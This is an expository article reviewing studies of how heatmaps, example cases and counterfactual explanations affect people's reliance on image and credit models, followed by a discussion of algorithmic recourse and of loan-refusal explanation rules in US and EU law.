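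The researchers also estimated the results for ordinary photographs alone, weighting each type of case by how often it occurs in practice. They compared users' accuracy with that of a simple rule that accepts a label if the network's confidence is above a threshold. On the dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time and people with neighbours 82.9%, while all the other groups did worse than the rule. The same neighbours therefore reduced people's accuracy in a test full of mistakes but improved it slightly on a more typical set. Part of that improvement may have come from people trusting the network more.

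On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the rule got 80.8%, people shown only the confidence score got 84.8%, and people shown heatmaps got up to 88.8%. People could add more to the network's answer on these photographs than on dog breeds, because most people know what a teapot looks like but can't tell similar breeds apart.

The difference in knowledge also affects how well neighbours work. In one example, the network misclassified a bee-eater as a lorikeet. Lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack, so even the nearest lorikeets looked wrong. But the Gordon setter and the Bernese mountain dog are so alike that the nearest images of the wrong breed may look right to anyone who isn't a dog expert.

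In a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who used neighbours were also more accurate, at 76.7% compared with 68.0% for the five who used Grad-CAM.

### How often people believe a wrong prediction

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured separately how much people believed right and wrong predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, 950 in all. They hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. Participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right.

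The four methods were Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet is a network that scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so its heatmap shows the numbers that produced the answer.

| Explanation (birds) | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
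| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Built-in explanations did not guarantee better judgment, since people did no better with ProtoTree than with Grad-CAM. The ranking of the methods also depended on the images. On ImageNet, the difference was 15.6 points for Grad-CAM and 1.6 for BagNet.

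Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but their study had no group without explanations, because with the names hidden such a group would have had nothing to judge. The study therefore can't show how many wrong predictions people would have believed without an explanation.

The second task made it harder to simply agree with the model. Participants saw explanations for four possible species side by side and had to pick the right one. When the model's answer was right, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

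When the model was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps identified the correct species only 26.4% of the time. When asked which species the model had chosen, they answered correctly in 53.6% of these cases. The heatmaps gave them some idea of what the model had decided, but almost no idea whether it was correct.

ProtoTree's poor results seem to come from its measure of similarity. Participants' ratings of how alike two patches looked barely correlated with the network's scores (a correlation of 0.06). The tree format probably wasn't the problem, because people answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

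Participants still valued explanations. To choose a model without explanations, they required it to be more accurate by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

### Examples that include the model's mistakes

Examples that come with the true answer and the model's prediction can do more than show a resemblance. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared such examples with LIME scores in a study of 26 people, most of whom knew machine learning well. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

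Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases with the model's prediction, plus LIME scores for eight of them and the two nearest training examples for the other eight. The model was right on 10 of the 16 (62.5%).

Alone, people were right 61.1% of the time on income and 60.0% on biographies. With LIME scores they reached 60.6% and 64.4%, and with examples 71.1% and 71.2%. Examples thus made people more accurate than either they or the model had been alone. Adding up the trials from both tasks shows where the advantage came from:

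| Model's prediction | Explanation | People right on their own | People right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | LIME scores | 95 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Right | Examples | 88 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Wrong | LIME scores | 31 of 78 | 16 of 78 |
| Wrong | Examples | 38 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

When the model was right, people did equally well with LIME scores or examples. When it was wrong, people shown LIME scores abandoned about half of their initially correct answers, while those shown examples abandoned few.

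Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and suggest two reasons for this. First, the scores disturbed people's own judgment more than the examples did. In the biographies, coloured highlights covered the text, which encouraged an approach one participant described as "scan the pink, scan the blue". The examples appeared separately, so people could read the case and form a view before looking at them. Second, people find it hard to judge whether a feature's exact weight is reasonable, and participants who couldn't decide often deferred to the model.

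The other reason is that the examples showed how the model had done on similar cases. In 23 trials, the model had been wrong about both neighbours. It was also wrong about the case itself in all 23, and participants correctly overrode it in 20. The bank's records contain a milder warning of this sort, because one of the three past applicants closest to the refused applicant repaid their loan, although the model would have refused them too.

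The same feature can falsely reassure people. The model was wrong in 78 trials. In 33 of these, it had been right about both neighbours, and participants reached the right answer in only 9 of those 33.

These are exploratory results from a small group, and thinking aloud probably made people more careful than usual. Participants also didn't reliably notice what helped them. Eleven preferred the feature scores, but seven of those had done better with examples.

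### Why another comparison found no advantage for examples

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared feature scores, neighbours and counterfactuals in randomized experiments. The two tasks were to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and what type of forest was on a piece of land. They checked whether each explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognize uncertain predictions, and led them to trust the model more when it was right than when it was wrong.

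Expertise made a large difference. Most people have some ideas about what makes a defendant likely to reoffend, and on that task, scores showing how much each feature contributed met more of the three goals than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals did not help people match their trust to the model's accuracy. Few people know much about forest types, and on that task many of the explanations met none of the goals.

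Neighbours did not lead to better decisions than feature scores in these experiments. According to Chen and colleagues, this is probably because Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, and always showed one from the predicted class and one from another. Participants never saw the model fail on a similar case, so they did not get the warning that proved most useful in the later study.

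People can understand that warning with little knowledge of the subject. They have to know something about forests to judge whether a feature should matter, but anyone can see that the model got both neighbours wrong. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. This result fits the explanation, but five people are too few to prove it.

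Counterfactuals have had far fewer tests of this kind than importance scores. Some researchers have tried them as a remedy for overreliance, for instance with seven therapists and ten laypeople who assessed the movements of stroke survivors, but such small groups can't settle whether they work. They may not, because the refused applicant's counterfactual shows how far they are from approval whether or not the refusal was a mistake. If the distance is very short, the officer would at least learn that the case was a close call.

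### Choosing examples that expose a mistake

If a method draws neighbours only from the predicted class, it picks the members of that class that look most like the case. When the prediction is wrong, these examples make the error hardest to notice.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, choose more typical examples instead. Their method first uses LIME to find the image regions that matter most for each class, and keeps those that matter across many images. It then computes the class's median image *P* and gives each training image *N* in the predicted class a penalty:

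L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ × (N − P)‖²

Each *Mᵢ* is a mask that keeps one important region and blanks out the rest. The three images with the lowest penalties become the explanation. The new image does not appear in the formula, so the method in effect shows prototypes of the predicted class.

In the experiment, 98 people judged a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script chosen to be unfamiliar. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. One group saw ordinary neighbours and the other saw the more typical examples. On a correctness scale from 1 to 5, the second group rated wrong readings lower than the first group did (2.49 versus 2.83) but rated right readings almost the same (4.33 versus 4.35). The second group also judged more of the readings correctly (70% versus 65%) and took less time per item (12.9 seconds versus 15.7).

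The gain is modest, but only the ratings of wrong readings changed noticeably, so it isn't just a change in how much people trusted the network. The digits were clean and centred, however, whereas the median of many photographs of dogs would be a blur. The study also had no group without examples. Participants who saw the typical examples didn't find them more helpful or trust the system more.

### Physicians with a marked X-ray or a typical one

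Physicians bring much more knowledge to a case than most participants in these studies. In 2022, researchers asked 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, to each diagnose eight chest X-rays using advice they were told came from an AI assistant. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

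| Advice | Correct diagnosis with a marked region | Correct diagnosis with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The marked region was significantly better when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, it was slightly worse, but that difference could be due to chance. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

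When the advice was right, the gap was largest for broken ribs, where 64% of diagnoses were correct with the box and 46% with the typical X-ray. A fracture is small and easy to overlook, so a box that shows where to look is useful. A typical X-ray shows what a fracture looks like, but the physician still has to find it in the patient's image.

The ImageNet users could usually see the object already and had to decide whether the label fitted. A heatmap over the object doesn't help with that, which may explain why neighbours beat heatmaps there but not here.

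The box also led physicians to adopt the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. They spent about 19 seconds on advice that came with a box and 23 on advice that came with a typical X-ray. Yet they rated the advice about equally useful in both groups, so they seem not to have noticed the effect.

Three radiologists, not a model, drew the boxes and chose the typical X-rays, and they made both more precise when the assistant's stated confidence was higher. The experiment therefore shows what well-made explanations can do, and a Grad-CAM map might do less. It also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

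### When a correct explanation misleads

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did include cases without explanations. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each reviewed 80 chest X-rays. For 20 of these, they saw only the model's suggested finding. For the other 60, they also saw a heatmap, a written explanation or both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

Written explanations led to significant overreliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the explanations, possibly because people could check the text against the area the heatmap marked.

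Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can be correct even if the diagnosis is wrong. For example, it may accurately describe a shadow on the lung that has a different cause. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanation persuaded participants to agree. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanation helped participants notice the mistake. When the model's suggestion was right, poor explanations led people to reject it.

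Explanations were therefore most useful when their quality matched that of the advice. A developer who improves every explanation equally may make the model's mistakes more convincing. This is a particular concern with language models, because they can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

### Differences between clinicians

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They worked in three stages at least a day apart, with 65 images in each. They made their estimates alone in the first stage, with a model's estimate in the second, and with both the model's estimate and its explanation in the third. The model was an adapted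 ProtoPNet, so the explanations showed heatmaps and matching parts of earlier scans.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, then to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second drop was not significant. Six clinicians improved in the last stage, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, one by 4.6 days. Since the explanations always came last, practice may account for some of the improvement.

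Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. People who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve (the correlation between their ratings and the change in error was −0.74). In the other studies, people's impressions were a poor guide, and this result may not hold up because it comes from only ten people.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether clinicians relied on the model appropriately. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than the clinician's own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was less accurate. The share of appropriate cases rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, but the change was not significant. In the last stage, clinicians ignored a better estimate from the model more than twice as often as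 they followed a worse one.

One reason may be that the explanations didn't match how sonographers work. They normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and none had used heatmaps before. One clinician found the explanations "very confusing" because the heatmaps and boxes often seemed unrelated to the scan. Another said the explanations had built trust and understanding. They may work better for people who have had time to learn them, but the study measured only first reactions.

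### Doing better than the model alone

The model in the ultrasound study was off by 9.4 days on average, less than the clinicians were at any stage, so they would have done better on average by copying it every time. When a model is more accurate than the people using it, an improvement in their estimates doesn't show that they have learned to spot its errors.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in earlier research, explanations had improved joint decisions only where the model alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team of person and model. In those cases, an explanation that simply makes people trust the model more raises the team's score. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), explanations rarely pass the stricter test of whether the person and the model together do better than either alone. People shown heatmaps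 or neighbours for ordinary ImageNet photographs did better than the confidence rule, but over half of that gain could come without any explanation. The examples in the study by Chen and colleagues passed the stricter test, on tasks that people and the model did about equally well.

Whether an explanation seems to help can therefore depend on what it is compared with. In Alufaisan and colleagues' *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), people tended to be more accurate when they saw a model's prediction, and they could tell to some extent when it was wrong. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to either result. If the researchers had compared people who saw explained predictions only with people who had no help, they could have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions.

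In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found that results from easier substitute tasks, such as guessing the model's output, did not predict how explanations would perform when people made actual decisions with the model. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict this either.

### Heatmaps as error flags at a new hospital

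Hospitals sometimes present heatmaps as a safeguard, assuming that a radiologist will notice when the map highlights the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether wrong findings come with less sensible maps. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, one in California and two in Hanoi.

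They measured how far a heatmap concentrates on the chest:

E = (share of the heatmap inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If 80% of the heatmap's colour lies in a chest that fills half the image, *E* is 1.6. Evenly spread colour gives 1. The competing signal was the margin, the gap between the network's score for a finding and the threshold for reporting it. For each signal, they computed the chance that a randomly chosen right finding scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. These are the results for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM:

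| Hospital | Heatmap on the chest | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| California | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmap measure was no better than chance at the two American hospitals, and weaker than the margin everywhere. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' findings were wrong, so there were plenty of errors to catch. But a false finding usually comes from a feature in the chest that looks like disease, and the heatmap marks that feature just as it would mark real disease.

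Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from two confidence signals (the margin and whether the network gave similar answers for an image and its mirror image), then added the heatmap measure. Even by the most favourable estimate, this raised the detector's score by at most 0.011. In Hanoi it lowered the convolutional network's score by 0.023. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such findings were more likely to be right.

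This is strong evidence against an automatic check of whether the heatmap falls on the chest. It is weaker evidence about radiologists, who were not part of the test and could judge whether a heatmap marks the right spot within the chest. But they would often find that it marks the wrong one. For findings in the California X-rays, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the diseased area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points marked by radiologists.

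The margin is also easy to show, since it comes from the model's score and requires no explanation method. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the convolutional network's findings with the largest margins cut the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps cut it only to 50.3%.

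## What a refused applicant can do with each explanation

A hospital can use a model's margin to decide which findings to check again, but the margin is of little use to someone who has just been refused a loan. That person may want to contest the decision by showing that it relied on wrong data or an unlawful criterion, or they may accept it and want to know how to get a loan next time. An explanation that helps with one of these aims can be poor for the other.

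### Contesting a decision and getting a better one

Suppose the bank recorded that an applicant had been in their job for 1 year when it was 5. With the right figure, their score would have been 0 and the bank would have approved the loan. A list of main reasons headed by "length of employment" would probably lead the applicant to check that figure. The nearest counterfactual, an income of 56 thousand instead of 40 thousand, would lead them to try to earn more, and the error might stay on file.

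Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the difference in similar terms. The main reasons for a refusal, which US credit law calls principal reasons, serve to justify the decision. They tell the applicant what counted against them, whether or not they can change it. A counterfactual offers guidance for the future. Because methods designed to give such guidance favour features that are easy to change, Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual could hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, and leave the applicant believing that the outcome had been within their control.

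A counterfactual search can be used to advise an applicant or to help them contest the decision, depending on which features it is allowed to change. A bank should exclude features the applicant can't change when giving advice, but include them when the aim is to let the applicant contest the decision. The search revealed the law-school network's use of race only because it was allowed to change race.

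The main reasons a lender gives for a refusal are less useful as advice. "Length of employment" doesn't tell the applicant how much longer they need to stay in their job, and the lender may not even have to say whether the period was too short or too long.

Similar cases can help a refused applicant contest the decision. The applicant could point to a past applicant with similar figures who repaid, or ask why the bank approved someone almost identical. Neither would prove that the refusal was wrong, but both would give the bank something specific to answer. As advice, similar cases are useful only if some of them ended in approval. An approved case gives the applicant a target that a real person has reached, although perhaps by means the applicant doesn't have. The bank would also have to avoid exposing its other customers' finances.

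### Features and actions

Main reasons and counterfactuals both mention only a few features. Barocas and colleagues argue that such explanations help people only under assumptions that lenders rarely justify. One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant can increase their income only indirectly, for example by asking for a raise, working more hours or finding another job, and these have different effects on the rest of the application.

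Another assumption is that the other features stay as they are. The refused applicant's counterfactual raises income to 56 and keeps 1 year in the job, but a new job resets the years to 0:

| What the applicant does | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a raise to 56 at once | 56 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves to a job that pays 56 | 56 | 15 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Moves to a job that pays 60 | 60 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
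| Moves to a job that pays 56 and waits a year | 56 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays two more years and gets a raise to 48 | 48 | 15 | 3 | 0 |

If an applicant follows the bank's suggestion by moving to a job paying 56 and reapplies at once, the bank refuses them again. An applicant who stays in the same job needs a much smaller raise than the counterfactual stated, because their time in the job grows while they wait. Barocas and colleagues use the same two cases, a job change and a raise. They add that the applicant may not know that length of employment matters, since the counterfactual doesn't mention features that should stay the same.

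The third assumption is that the model doesn't change. Lenders routinely retrain their models, for example after a recession or when borrowers change their behaviour, possibly in response to the explanations themselves. If the bank raised its threshold from 0 to 0.2 while the applicant was working towards an income of 56, they would need 60 by the time they reached it. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the stated change gets the loan. The bank would then sometimes have to lend to people whom its current model rates as bad risks.

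Advice can also fail when more of something doesn't always raise an applicant's score. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that scores people higher if they have been in their job for two to four years, but lower after five. An applicant advised to stay in their job longer could overshoot and end up worse off. Loans also have interest rates, so a lender that tells an applicant how to qualify has to choose which rate to aim for, and it could choose the one that earns it the most.

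These examples are constructed, so they show how the advice can go wrong but not how often. To give advice that fits an applicant's life, a bank would need to know about their health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade their privacy.

### Advice based on causes

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) respond by searching for the easiest set of actions that would lead to approval once their side effects have taken place, rather than the nearest case that the model would approve. They describe the side effects with a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on others.

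In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. Ordinary counterfactuals would tell them to reach a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in this situation save 30% of their salary. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to work out:

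1. Find the part of the applicant's balance that their salary doesn't explain: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recompute the balance, keeping the unexplained part: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the range of that feature. By this measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

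The bank's applicant could benefit in the same way. If every extra thousand in income let them reduce their debt by 0.3 thousand, a raise to 50 in their present job would bring the debt down to 12 and the score up to 0. The counterfactual gave an income of 56 because it held the debt fixed.

Side effects can also work against a person. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who are advised to move to higher ground for a better rice harvest. If the temperature falls by 1 °C for every 100 metres they climb, the predicted harvest may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual generally produces the case it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. Otherwise, the person may still get the decision they want, but the counterfactual no longer guarantees it.

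The causal approach also separates features that a person can't change directly from those that can't change at all. Applicants can't set their own credit score, but it may rise after they increase their savings. A method that excluded the credit score from its search would miss this effect.

Karimi and colleagues tested the approach on German credit data. The model classed a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 as a risk. Following the nearest counterfactual would have meant waiting six years. With their method, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period and take 42% less effort. For 50 rejected people, the actions from earlier methods took on average 39% more effort than those from the new method with one type of model, and 65% more with another.

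These reductions in effort depend on the causal model being right. Karimi and colleagues chose which features affect which in the credit data and estimated the strength of the effects by regression, but nobody checked whether a real borrower who followed the advice would see those effects. They accept that the true causal model is rarely known, but reply that ordinary counterfactuals also make a causal assumption, usually unstated, that the features don't affect each other. That is a fair reply, but the bank still doesn't have the true causal model. The researchers also left the job change, where one action alters both income and length of employment, to later work.

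The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning (2022)* reports a proof that no method can guarantee recourse (actions that would reverse the decision) without the full causal model. A follow-up method needs to know only which features affect which, not the exact equations, and finds actions that succeed with high probability.

### Useful advice can't always be stable

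*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, attributions that show applicants how to change the decision cannot always give similar advice to two people whose incomes differ by a few pounds, even though similar advice seems reasonable.

They treat an explanation as a direction, with one number for each feature. The direction φ(x) provides recourse for a person with features *x* if

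φ(x) = α(y − x), with α > 0

where *y* is a case that the person can reach and that gives them the outcome they want. In other words, the explanation has to point towards some reachable solution, although it may get the distance wrong. If there is no reachable solution, it may say anything. An explanation is stable if a small enough change in the input always produces only a small change in the explanation. The theorem states that however far people can move, there is a continuous model for which no method that returns a single direction can both provide recourse to everyone who could have it and be stable.

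Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the reason with a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let *x* be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. Suppose the website accepts the picture if *x* is at most −1 or at least 1, and users can change *x* by up to 1.5.

| *x* | −1 or less | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 or more |
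|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would work | Accepted already | Darken the background | Darken or lighten it | Lighten the background | Accepted already |

The explanation must be negative in the second column and positive in the fourth. If it changes smoothly, it has to pass through zero somewhere in the middle column. An applicant at that point gets no direction, even though people in the middle column have two ways to succeed. If the explanation instead jumps from "darken" to "lighten", two nearly identical pictures get opposite advice.

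Widely used heatmap methods can fail to show a user what to change. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SHAP and LIME all gave every pixel the same score, but changing every pixel equally would not have changed the contrast. The user could have fixed the picture by darkening the background.

This theorem covers any method that gives a single direction, including counterfactuals, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns complete and linear scores. It doesn't apply to the bank's weighted sum, because the approved cases all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the nearest one never changes abruptly. But adding a single squared feature can bring the problem back, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models of any complexity, including decision trees and neural networks.

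If a bank has to choose, they think it should give up stability, because advice that doesn't lead to a loan has failed at its main purpose. The jumps in advice happen only at exceptional points, but that doesn't help much, because everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

Their more promising solution is to give several directions instead of one. In the middle column, the website would tell users that they can either darken or lighten the background. From one end of the line to the other, the list gains an option and later loses one, but the advice never reverses. Another possibility is to explain the decision using a more abstract feature, since "increase the contrast" would be sound advice for every rejected picture.

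Lenders have a reason to resist offering several options, because a long enough list lets people reconstruct the model, as Barocas and colleagues point out. The bank's model is an extreme case, since anyone who knows it is a weighted sum can work out how it would decide every other application from just three counterfactuals, one for each feature.

### What the law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific reasons. This requirement comes mainly from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination. The lender must disclose the actual reasons and include every principal one, though in practice it lists no more than four. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official interpretation, which Barocas and colleagues quote, the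 lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short".

The official interpretation suggests two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For the refused applicant, suppose that the people who just passed have an average income of 46, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job:

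| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Applicants who just passed | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Length of employment ranks first in the first comparison and last in the second. Both comparisons follow the official guidance, and the first gives the same numbers as SHAP with the average applicant as its baseline. The applicant can't learn from either one what would have been enough for approval. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders use these methods.

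In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which comes close to a counterfactual. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court in charge,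 which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Involving an outside authority matters when an applicant contests a decision, because whoever controls the model can make its explanations look better than its actual decisions.

The AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so credit scoring qualifies.

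As of December 2026, it is unclear when an applicant can first use this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the exceptions listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* don't include Article 86. But an amendment published in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The right therefore seems to apply already, although the classification it depends on does not. The amendment also exempts most high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 for the model it uses today.

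Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect, because the data protection right takes precedence. For now, the 2025 judgment is probably more useful to the refused applicant than Article 86, provided that the refusal counts as an automated decision.

None of these laws requires a bank to give advice that will work. An applicant could receive a lawful explanation in either system, move to a better-paid job and be refused again.

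### Which explanations people find fair

People may also decide whether to contest a refusal based on how fair the explanation makes it seem. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge decisions in areas such as loans and car insurance. They compared four styles of explanation: importance scores, counterfactuals, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same groups. For car insurance, the case-based explanation described an earlier customer with a similar record who later had an accident.

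When each participant saw only one style of explanation, the style made no clear difference, and the type of decision mattered more. Participants who saw several styles tended to find the case-based one less fair, perhaps partly because some objected to generalizations from other people. A single past customer is also weak evidence, and the refused applicant might reasonably ask why another person's default should count against them.

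*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with 160 online workers, also found that people considered case-based explanations less fair. The workers judged a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. For some defendants, the prediction would have changed if their race had been different. Counterfactuals were particularly good at making the workers notice that these cases were unfair.

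People may therefore give low fairness ratings because they dislike the form of an explanation, as they seem to with past cases, or because they have correctly seen that a decision was unfair. A bank that chose its explanations by average rating would risk dropping the ones that reveal discrimination. Neither experiment tested what people do when they are refused themselves, such as whether they contest the decision and whether they succeed.
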